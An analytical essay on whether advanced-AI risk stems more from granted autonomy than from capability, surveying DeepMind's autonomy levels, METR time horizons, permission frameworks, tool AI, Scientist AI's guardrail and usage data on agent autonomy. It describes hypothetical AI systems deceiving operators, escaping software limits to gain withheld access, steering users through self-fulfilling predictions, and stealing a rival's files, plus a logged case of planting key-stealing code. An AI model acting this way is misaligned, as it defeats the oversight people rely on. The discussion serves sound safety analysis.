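# Does Risk from Advanced AI Depend More on Granted Autonomy than on Raw Capability?

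## Capability and autonomy as separate scales in Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI"

The risk an artificial intelligence (AI) system poses depends on what it can do and on what people let it do. Capability is how well a system can perform and over how wide a range of tasks. Granted autonomy is the set of decisions and actions that people let it take without approving each one. Researchers and policymakers disagree about which matters more. If capability is the main source of danger, the remedy is to limit or slow the building of powerful models, but if granted autonomy is, such models may be acceptable as long as people keep approving what they do.

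Suppose a company uses one model to look after its customer database. At first the model only answers an engineer's questions, and the engineer types every command. This makes it a tool AI, a system that gives information or recommendations and leaves every action to people. Later the company lets the model write and run commands itself, after the engineer approves each one. Finally it lets the model work alone overnight as an agent, an AI system that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal, usually through software tools. The model's capability is the same in all three cases. Suppose that in each case it produces the same faulty command, which would delete customer records. In the first, the records are lost only if the engineer copies out the mistake, and in the second, only if the engineer overlooks it. In the third, the records are deleted before anyone sees the command.

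Capability can also change while the arrangement stays fixed. If the company switches to a model that is far better at finding security holes, but still lets it only answer questions, a dishonest employee can ask it how to break into another firm's systems. Misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to do harm, can therefore grow even when the system is granted no autonomy. Misalignment, in which a system pursues ends that its developers and users did not intend, is a harder case. Both capability and autonomy could matter there, and it is less obvious that people can keep the two separate.

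### The two scales

"Levels of AGI", a paper from Google DeepMind (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), proposes rating capability and autonomy separately. Its aim is to make progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) measurable. The term usually refers to a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The paper replaces that single threshold with six levels of performance, which it applies separately to narrow and general systems. A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

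| Performance level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
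| 4: Exceptional ("Virtuoso" in the original version) | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None yet; this would be artificial superintelligence (ASI) |

A general system earns its level by meeting the standard on most cognitive tasks, so it may do much better than that on some of them. The level depends on what the system can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. "Levels of AGI" uses this rule because a definition that required deployment would introduce legal and social hurdles unrelated to the technology. The rule also makes a second scale necessary. A model isolated on a laboratory server could count as superhuman, but its performance level would reveal little about the harm it was in a position to do.

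The second scale describes how people and the system share the work.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Capability likely to unlock it | Risks at this level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: No AI | The human does everything | None | Those that exist already |
| 1: AI as a Tool | The human controls the task and automates routine parts | Competent Narrow AI | Loss of skills; disruption of established industries |
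| 2: AI as a Consultant | The AI has a substantial role, but only on request | Expert Narrow AI; Emerging AGI | Over-trust; radicalisation; targeted manipulation |
| 3: AI as a Collaborator | Human and AI work as equals and coordinate goals | Expert Narrow AI; Competent AGI | Treating the AI as a person; rapid social change |
| 4: AI as an Expert | The AI leads; the human guides it or does subtasks | Expert AGI | Mass job losses; widespread ennui; decline of human exceptionalism |
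| 5: AI as an Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional AGI; ASI | Misalignment; concentration of power |

Morris and colleagues write that rising capabilities "unlock new interaction paradigms, but do not determine them". They compare AI with self-driving cars. Even when fully self-driving cars are widely available, driving schools and examiners will want cars that the learner steers, and a driver may want to steer in weather that blinds the sensors. Similarly, a developer could build an AGI and decline to deploy it autonomously, or could give it more freedom in some settings than in others.

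"Levels of AGI" uses "unlock" somewhat loosely, for the capability level at which people possibly could, or likely would, successfully deploy and adopt a given way of working. The term is therefore partly a forecast of what people will do, and the paper describes the two scales as correlated. It still claims that designers and users have a choice about autonomy at every level of capability. That claim would be true even if most of them chose more autonomy each time a better model made it worthwhile.

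### Where the scales run together

Treating capability and autonomy as separate scales works best at the lower levels. Below Expert AGI, Morris and colleagues expect risks to come more from human actions, such as misuse, than from the system itself. Some risks shrink as capability grows, since an Expert AGI should make fewer mistakes than a Competent one.

Capability and autonomy are harder to tell apart near the top of the scales. "Levels of AGI" predicts that existential and other extreme risks will emerge mostly at the Exceptional AGI and ASI levels, and gives the example of a system that outperforms its operators on a broad range of tasks and deceives them to reach a badly specified goal. It also lists misalignment as a risk of Autonomy Level 5, which those same two capability levels unlock. Because the most dangerous levels of capability and autonomy appear together, the table cannot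 show which is responsible for the risk. A superintelligence restricted to answering questions would help separate them, but the table has no row for one. Such a system would not obviously be safe, since operators act on the answers they get and it could deceive them through advice alone.

The definition of Autonomy Level 5 raises another difficulty. According to "Levels of AGI", the definition implies that the system can act in an aligned fashion without continuous oversight and knows when to consult people. Yet the paper lists misalignment as one of the two risks for that level. The two statements are compatible if the level describes the deployment people intend and the risk is that they have misjudged the system. But Level 5 then combines a permission that people grant with a property of the system, and people can grant the permission to a system that lacks the property. For example,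 anyone can give a mediocre, unreliable agent full control of a mailbox. The paper's table pairs each autonomy level with the capability at which it is likely to work, so it leaves out the mismatched pairings, which are an obvious place to look for accidents.

### Permission and skill

Some of this trouble comes from the word "autonomy." In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) treat it as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. This is better called autonomous skill, the ability to complete long tasks without help, which is a kind of capability. A system can have a lot of this skill without permission to use it, just as a junior surgeon may be able to perform an operation that the hospital does not yet let her perform alone. Lassiter and Bent also find no standard definition of "agent." They note that OpenAI emphasizes independent completion of tasks, while Anthropic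 emphasizes a model's control over its own process and tools.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measure of autonomous skill. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's staff have experts in software, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt a large set of tasks, and record how long they take. They run the model several times on each task and fit a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's horizon, the standard curve has the form

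P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour time horizon, despite its name, measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can act on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people would. An agent also does not necessarily have even odds of success on every task as long as its horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

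Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold in a year.

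The trend is more certain than any single estimate. For Opus 4.6 the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and most of the human times in the new task set are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of the time horizon may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The working-week figure also applies to tasks with a checkable answer. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated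 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A model's time horizon doesn't determine how much an employer lets it do. An employer can still require a model with a week-long horizon to wait for approval at every step. But a longer horizon makes this approval more burdensome, because a manager who checks every step of a week's work saves little by delegating it.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, offer a cleaner scale for permission than DeepMind's. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, treat it as a design decision, and grade it by the user's role. To show that capability can stay fixed while autonomy varies, they keep an agent's model, tools and computer the same and give it a single request, to help a user understand the economic impact of generative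 AI in the United States.

A user acting as an operator plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked. A collaborator edits the agent's draft plan, divides the work with the agent, and can take over at any time. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and does most of the research itself and asks the user questions. The user can pause it or request changes but may be unable to take over directly. An approver hears from the agent only when the stakes are high. An observer watches and has little control beyond an emergency stop.

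Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from the range of actions open to an agent. A program that can only call a calculator might run all day without supervision, which makes it highly autonomous but nearly harmless. Unsupervised action becomes dangerous when the system also has access to important tools, data, accounts or networks.

At ExxonMobil, the oil company, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turned the distinction into a review procedure. Reviewers first give a system an Autonomous Capability Level, from C1 (a pattern-recognition model, say) to C5 (a system able to run a whole operation). That grade caps the Allowed Autonomy Level, so a C3 system can receive at most A3. The reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable and may settle on a lower level:

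- At A1 the agent does a small task each time a person calls on it.
- At A2 it gives advice, and people carry out every action.
- At A3 it acts under supervision, with approval, a way to undo the step, or some other safeguard.
- At A4 it pursues a goal within fixed limits, and nobody approves single steps.
- At A5 people set policies and the agent makes the decisions.

If even A1 looks too risky, the system goes back for redesign. The risk depends largely on whether people can undo a mistake, as they can with a coding agent's changes to a software repository but not with commands to an industrial chemical process. Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to stay between A1 and A3. They describe a data engineering agent, already in use, that rated high on capability but received a lower level of permission.

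This is good evidence that an organisation can set permission separately from capability, at least on paper. But a permission level only limits a system that stays within it. An agent at A2 can only give advice because the surrounding software provides no way for it to act. That arrangement is sound if the model cannot get around the software, but weaker if the model is expert at finding flaws in it.

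### A toy model

A simple formula shows how much depends on this. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and it covers harm from a system's own acts, leaving misuse aside:

chance of harm = d × c × a

Here d is the chance that the system attempts a harmful act, c is the chance that it can carry the act out, and a is the chance that it has unchecked access, meaning that it can reach what it needs and nobody reviews the step. Misalignment raises d. If a system is misaligned, goal-directedness also raises d. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system favours some outcomes in the world and picks outputs that bring them about.

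If d is 0.01 and a is 0.1, a weak model with c at 0.2 has a 0.0002 chance of causing harm, or 1 in 5,000. A stronger model with c at 0.8 has a 0.0008 chance, four times as high, but the people in charge can cancel the increase by cutting a to 0.025. If they cut a to zero, the chance of harm is zero however capable the model is. As long as the factors are independent, doubling c raises the chance of harm as much as doubling a, so neither has priority in the formula. The practical argument for focusing on autonomy is that people can reduce a without giving up a better model.

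Now suppose the stronger model can also obtain access in half of the cases where people have withheld it. Then a becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.55, and the chance of harm rises to 0.0044, 22 times the starting figure. Withdrawing all the access people had granted would now reduce the risk only slightly, because a would still be 0.5 and the chance of harm 0.0040.

Autonomy could rise with capability if a more capable system breaks out of its limits, or if people trust a better model with more. In both cases, capability adds to risk directly and also by increasing autonomy. The dispute therefore depends on whether autonomy stays independent of capability as models improve.

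## Three proposals for capable AI that does not act

One way to separate autonomy from capability is to build a very capable system that never acts. Holden Karnofsky proposed leaving the last step, execution, out of the program. Eric Drexler proposed dividing general ability among many services that each finish a limited job and stop. Yoshua Bengio wants a system that has no goals to act on.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

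Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, first described the idea in an exchange with the investor Jaan Tallinn, which GiveWell (2011) published. He developed it in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group working on how to give a superintelligent agent safe goals. A reader reposted the relevant part as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012).

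His example is Google Maps, which scores many routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The software isn't designed to maximise anything by getting the driver to accept, so tricking anyone would serve no purpose.

In Karnofsky's general version, a tool and an agent first run the same computation to find the action that would maximise some quantity given the existing data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it with its likely results and the other high-scoring options. Wherever programmers can separate the computation from the execution, they can build a tool instead of an agent. Karnofsky thought nearly all existing software allowed this separation. He also suspected, with less confidence, that intelligence in general works by listing and scoring possible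 actions before taking any.

Some critics told Karnofsky that a program able to rewrite its own code would inevitably become an agent. He replied that people could run a tool through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and end up with a better tool. Others pointed out that collecting data is a kind of action. His tool would treat its data as fixed and recommend any further collection to its users. He added that people could later let it skip some steps of human review once experience showed that those steps worked as intended, so even the original proposal for tool AI included a way to grant autonomy gradually.

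Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He distrusted the analogy with Google Maps, which is far simpler than a human brain. The winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings, blended 107 algorithms, and its individual predictions are much harder to explain. A tool like that could show users its answer without giving them much insight into it.

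Plans also become harder to display as they become more general. A driver mostly cares about travel time, but a plan to cure a disease could have thousands of side effects, and the tool has to pick a few to mention. Picking well requires information about what people care about, which is much of what the Singularity Institute was trying to work out for agents. A commenter on the repost raised another difficulty. The tool could predict what would happen if people carried out an action, or what would happen if the program recommended it. The second prediction includes how the advice affects its readers, and a tool that uses that prediction to choose its output is steering them.

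Stuart Armstrong argued in *Tools want to become agents* (2014) that a tool could recommend being turned into an agent. Suppose someone asks the tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they control, which include the tool itself. For many goals, the best plan may be to have the tool pursue the goal as an agent, and that plan looks better the more capable the tool is. The recommendation could also be indirect, such as a plan in which people constantly consult the tool and always follow its advice.

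The owner can still refuse. Armstrong's argument therefore gives people a reason to grant autonomy, and that reason gets stronger as capability grows, but it doesn't show that a tool could gain autonomy unless people grant it. Karnofsky had already considered the related prediction that developers would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that developers that reckless would also ignore the Singularity Institute's safety theories, so security measures would be needed to stop them. That is a fair answer to the Institute, but it doesn't refute the prediction, and Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* later added economic and technical grounds for it.

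### Drexler's AI services

Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether general ability requires a single system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described Comprehensive AI Services, a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task within limits on time and resources. A laboratory looking for a drug might use one service to search the literature, another to propose molecules and a third to predict side effects. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could come to perform any task people wanted done.

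Developers would automate AI research in the same way, one task after another, such as writing code, designing models and running tests, until AI was improving AI with little human labour. No single system would have to rewrite itself or hold a long-term goal. The services could also supply agents, but people who chose not to order one would still have access to the full range of abilities.

The main objection is that people will choose agents because agents are useful. A shop owner would rather give one instruction to run the business than coordinate forty services, and a system that keeps track of the whole business can respond faster than a person passing results between narrow services. Drexler later said that, under his model, dangerous agents could emerge easily. His proposal is better read as an argument that high capability does not require agents than as a forecast that nobody will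 build them.

The services could also combine to form an agent. If one proposes a plan, a second executes it, and a third checks the result and prompts the first for another plan, the combination acts toward a goal even though each service only finishes its own task. To prevent this, someone has to keep a person in the loop.

### Scientist AI

Neither proposal explains what a very capable system would do if it obtained the means to act. Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). LawZero plans to build a system, the Scientist AI, that would have no reason to use such means toward any particular goal, even if it obtained them.

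*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. LawZero aims to raise intelligence while limiting the other two.

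Limiting goal-directedness could help where withholding access fails. In the toy model above, a strong model that could obtain half of the access people had withheld had a 0.0044 chance of causing harm. Reducing d, the chance that it attempts a harmful act, from 0.01 to 0.0001 would lower the chance of harm to 0.000044. This is less than a quarter of the weak model's risk, even though the strong model could still obtain half of the withheld access.

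**Contextualization.** In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio points out that language models start by imitating text written by people pursuing goals, so they may reproduce those goals too. LawZero proposes rewriting the training data. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues allow only direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven statements to enter the data as facts. Everything else is recorded as something someone said, with the source and date. For example, the data would state that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ claimed in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward, rather than presenting the claim as fact.

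The central component, the Predictor, learns from these records to estimate the probability that a statement is true. For the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, it might output 0.05. It aims to match the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a broad set of starting assumptions and all the data. To explain why the Flat Earth Society wrote what it did, the Predictor has to estimate how likely the society's claim is to be true. Bengio and colleagues expect most of the explanations to rely on facts, because a single fact can account for what many different sources say.

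This answers the worry about human goals only in part, because the Predictor still needs an accurate model of how people pursue their goals to predict them well. Bengio and colleagues reply that it can model a schemer without scheming itself. They also argue that someone could in principle recover an ordinary next-word predictor from a good Predictor, which they offer as evidence that contextualization loses no ability. If so, anyone free to query the system that way could also use it to imitate goal-directed people. Fornasiere and colleagues would let the public ask only factual questions, and none about how agents behave, but people would have to maintain that limit on access.

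**Consequence-invariant training.** A system can also acquire goals from the rewards it receives. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* imagines a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict the World Cup. He can guarantee a correct prediction by saying that Brazil will lose and then throwing the game. A predictor rewarded for accurate forecasts might similarly learn to make its forecasts come true. The Scientist AI's training therefore must not reward anything that a prediction causes. It can use only a fixed set of past data, which rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes. It also rules out less obvious forms of selection, such as deploying several versions and keeping the one whose forecasts came true most often.

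The Predictor still has to anticipate the effects of its own answers, since a published forecast of a bank run can start one. This is the problem the commenter raised about tool AI. LawZero's solution is to have the Predictor estimate, for each possible answer, how likely the event would be if that answer were given. Training rewards the accuracy of these estimates and does not favour an answer for leading to a preferred result. If several answers would be self-fulfilling, separate code chooses between them by criteria that people can inspect.

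Bengio and colleagues define the property by reshuffling possible futures. If s is a reshuffling that leaves the past and all the starting probabilities unchanged, a consequence-invariant predictor Q satisfies

Q(y | x) = Q(sy | sx)

for every statement y and context x. In other words, it treats interchangeable futures alike. In one of their examples, a counter moves left or right along a number line, and the predictions influence which way it goes. If the predictor pushes the counter toward +5 from one side, it has to push equally hard toward −5 on the other, so it cannot drive the counter to +5 from everywhere. It could still drive it to zero, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world contains, and Bengio and colleagues leave that unanalysed.

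**The guardrail.** Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates the probability p of a harm specified by the designers, both if the system answers and if it abstains. The guardrail converts each probability to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if answering would raise the log-odds by at least a threshold amount.

Suppose the probability of harm is 1% if the system answers and 0.1% if it abstains. The log-odds are about −4.6 and −6.9, a difference of 2.3, so a threshold of 1 blocks the answer. An answer that raised the probability from 0.1% to 0.2% would add only 0.7 and be allowed. Ten such answers, if their effects added up in log-odds, would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to about 50%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and set a separate limit on the total, but developers must check or assume that a given deployment stays within it. The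 comparison also treats abstaining as safe, which it may not be if the question comes from a doctor in an emergency.

### The July 2026 safety case

An ideal Predictor would match the Bayesian posterior exactly, and the posterior has no goals. A real one will not match it exactly, and might consistently underestimate some harm, which would let dangerous answers pass the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues try to show that training is very unlikely to produce a Predictor that errs in this way.

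They sort the possible Predictors into bands according to training loss, which measures distance from the ideal. A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm by more than the total limit, compared with never answering. Their theorem is that at every step of training

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts, and C is the most that training can multiply that share within a band. If at most one in a billion Predictors in each band were dangerous, and training could multiply this by no more than 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a million.

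The short proof assumes that C is finite and adds up the bands, so the result depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. To let a chatbot seriously damage the mental health of 100 users, a guardrail might have to misjudge 100 critical moments with each user. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They argue that C is small because training never rewards an answer for its consequences, and so does not favor these rare Predictors.

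The figure's assumption of independence is doubtful because a single flaw, such as a tendency to underrate slow psychological harm, could produce all 10,000 errors together. The theorem doesn't make this assumption, and Bengio and colleagues offer the figure only to give a sense of scale. They acknowledge that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the relevant errors barely affect the training loss. Nobody can compute C or R directly. Researchers could disprove a low value of R by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not confirm it.

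The wider argument also assumes that the starting beliefs are neutral and that nobody has selected the data to steer the result. Because it measures danger by the posterior, it does not protect against hazards that the data do not reveal.

The safety case leaves out misuse, honest mistakes and the safety of agents that people build on the Predictor, though LawZero expects the guardrail to help against misuse. In its example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system gives no answer. The theorem does not establish that the guardrail would catch such requests reliably.

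Contextualization is also unfinished. Bengio and colleagues state what it has to achieve but provide no complete method. LawZero needs that method before it can train the Predictor they describe, because they do not plan to start from an existing language model. The safety case for the Scientist AI is a mathematical argument and reports no experiments, and in late November 2026 LawZero's *Research* page listed no experiments with a trained Predictor. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components. Be Giant reports that the first working products are due in 2027.

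### From predictor to agent

Critics of the Scientist AI object that a system that predicts can too easily be turned into one that acts. Fornasiere and colleagues count a chess engine as goal-directed, because it prefers winning to losing, but not a classifier trained only to match observations. But someone could train a classifier to rate chess moves and connect it to a program that plays the top-rated move. The same classifier, unchanged, would then be playing chess.

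LawZero largely accepts this. Fornasiere and colleagues write that a text predictor "can easily be given goal-directedness" through the software around it or through further training. Bengio and colleagues say that a system can be an agent even if the Predictor inside it is not. They answer that the goal is then in ordinary code, where people can read and change it, while the Predictor's estimates stay honest.

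If the programmer switched the chess program to play the lowest-rated move, the classifier's ratings would stay the same and the program would start to lose. A player that wanted to win would change its ratings so that the good moves were still played. People who put a disinterested predictor inside an agent can therefore correct the agent without the predictor working against them. They can also give the agent a harmful goal, and the predictor would help it pursue that goal just as well unless the guardrail intervened.

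The Scientist AI thus leaves the decision about autonomy with people, and LawZero doesn't intend to rule out agents. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as a direction of LawZero's current research. According to Be Giant, the Scientist AI will first be used to evaluate the actions of other systems, such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and block actions that seem too risky. Those agents could then act without a person approving each step, and their safety would depend partly on how well the Predictor estimates harm.

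## Whether autonomy will be withheld: Gwern's argument, usage data and rules

All three proposals leave people free to build an agent, so their value depends on whether people will choose not to. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, predicts that people will build agents. It argues that agents will be worth more because they don't have to wait for a person, and more intelligent because they can choose what to learn from.

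### The cost of waiting for a person

The economic step applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a whole process gains when one part of it speeds up. If human review takes a share h of the total time, and AI makes everything else s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

This can't exceed 1/h, however large s becomes. Gwern's example is a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. Even if the program gets much faster, the firm can trade at most twice as fast as it does now.

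As models improve, the same human review also takes up a larger share of the time a task takes. Suppose an insurance claim takes 100 minutes to process, including five for a manager's review. Dropping the review would save 5% of the time. If AI then does the other 95 minutes of work a hundred times faster, the claim takes just under six minutes, five of which are the review. Dropping the review would now let the insurer process each claim about six times as fast.

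The pressure is weaker than the formula suggests when individual decisions don't need to be fast. The insurer can hire more managers to review claims in parallel, which raises its wage bill but avoids the delay. A trading firm can't do this, because the price will have moved by the time anyone reviews the trade. Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes in 2012 when faulty software flooded the market with orders. Gwern finds this unsurprising in a business that can't keep many people in the loop. But such losses are also a reason to keep people there, and he accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents.

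Human involvement can also make results worse. In "advanced chess", where human players team up with programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, according to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, teams increasingly won by exploiting their opponents' human errors, including mouse slips. Chess players find out quickly whether their contribution helps, but a hospital or ministry may not find out quickly whether a human reviewer helps, so it could keep a useless one for years or drop a useful one.

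### Learning by acting

In the learning step, "action" has a very broad meaning that includes a program's choices about which part of an input to examine, how long to compute and which examples to train on. A program that has to find a material's melting point to within a thousandth of the possible range needs on the order of 1,000 measurements if the temperatures are random. If it can choose each temperature, it can halve the range every time and finish in about ten. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human moves. It then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, and reached positions that no human game had contained.

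Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must perform at least as well as the best tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, so it can do everything a tool can. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and that it looks far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

The proof is sound under those conditions, but it concerns performance and gives no evidence that an agent will behave like a tool just because it can. Suppose a company scores systems on how much they find out about a market. The best tool scores 70, a careful agent scores 75, and an agent that also breaks into a rival's files scores 80. This is consistent with the proof, since the best agent outscores the best tool. But the company will select the agent that steals over the careful one unless its scoring penalizes theft.

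The learning step is also weaker evidence about granted autonomy than it seems, because a laboratory can let a program play millions of games on an isolated computer and afterwards allow it only to recommend moves. Learning by acting requires real-world permissions mainly when the useful data must come from outside the computer, such as from a chemistry laboratory or a firm's customers. It may also increase risk by making a system more goal-directed, which LawZero's training rules are meant to prevent. In the toy model, greater goal-directedness would raise the chance that a system attempts a harmful act, but not the chance that it has unchecked access.

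Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, disputes that AI systems get much of their intelligence from acting. He accepts that people will build agents and does not insist on always having a human in the loop. He claims that tools and agents specialise, and that training a large model to predict a fixed body of data is very hard to beat as a way of turning computation into intelligence. He described GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, as an "intelligence forklift" that took 99.9% of the computation, with a light adapter on top that made it useful as a chatbot.

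Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error with rewards, has done much more since 2024 than the word "adapter" suggests. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared models' scores on a general capability index with their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces the figures:

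| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at prediction, but o3 scored 22 points higher. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). GPT-4.5 was the best predictor of the four but scored 12 points below o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly equal loss scored 130, 133 and 140.

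Barak was right about where the computation went, since reinforcement learning took only a small share of it in the first reasoning models. These models also owed much of their improvement to writing out far longer chains of reasoning before answering. But that small share produced a large share of the gain, and deciding how long to think is one of the actions on Gwern's list. On the evidence since 2024, Gwern was closer to the truth about how the most capable systems would learn. Yet o3 can still be deployed in a chat window where it only answers questions.

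### How much autonomy users grant

The best public data on how much autonomy people allow AI agents come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which studies Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and other software that customers build on Claude. A turn in Claude Code is measured from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

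That growth continued smoothly through the release of new models. Anthropic infers that capability was not the only cause, since better models alone should have produced jumps, and suggests that users were also learning to trust the tool. The inference is reasonable but fairly weak, because a sudden gain in capability could also produce a gradual rise in autonomy if users need weeks to discover what a new model can do. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled and people perhaps returned from holiday projects to narrower work tasks.

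Claude Code asks for approval of every action unless the user changes the setting. New users ran it with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. They seem to have moved from approving each step in advance to watching and stepping in. Some of the difference may be selection, because people who distrust the tool are less likely to reach 750 sessions. Watching is a weaker check than approving each step when people can't undo a mistake.

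If the economic step is right, approval will disappear first on tasks with many steps, and the study gives this some support. Humans had some involvement in 87% of tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command) on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Claude restored some of the lost supervision by stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic cautions that it may not have stopped at the right moments.

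Across 998,481 tool calls by customers' software, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way and 0.8% appeared irreversible. That is still about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample. Claude also rated the calls for autonomy and risk from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the ratings over groups of similar actions:

| Action | Autonomy | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checking that a computer system is running properly | 8.0 | 1.1 |
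| Sending reminders of meetings | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Planting disguised code that steals access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |

High autonomy often went with low risk, as with the meeting reminders. These groups come from the extremes of the sample, so they don't establish a general correlation, but few groups scored high on both measures. The last row may well describe a safety test. Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest actions were tests, and it can't tell whether the trades were real.

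All of this data comes from one company, and Claude produced the ratings. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering. The study looks at customers' tool calls one at a time, so it would miss a harmful plan made up of harmless steps. People may also have reviewed some of the work later, where Anthropic couldn't see it. The company concludes that models could already handle more autonomy than they exercise. If so, the economic pressure had not yet removed most people from the loop by early 2026.

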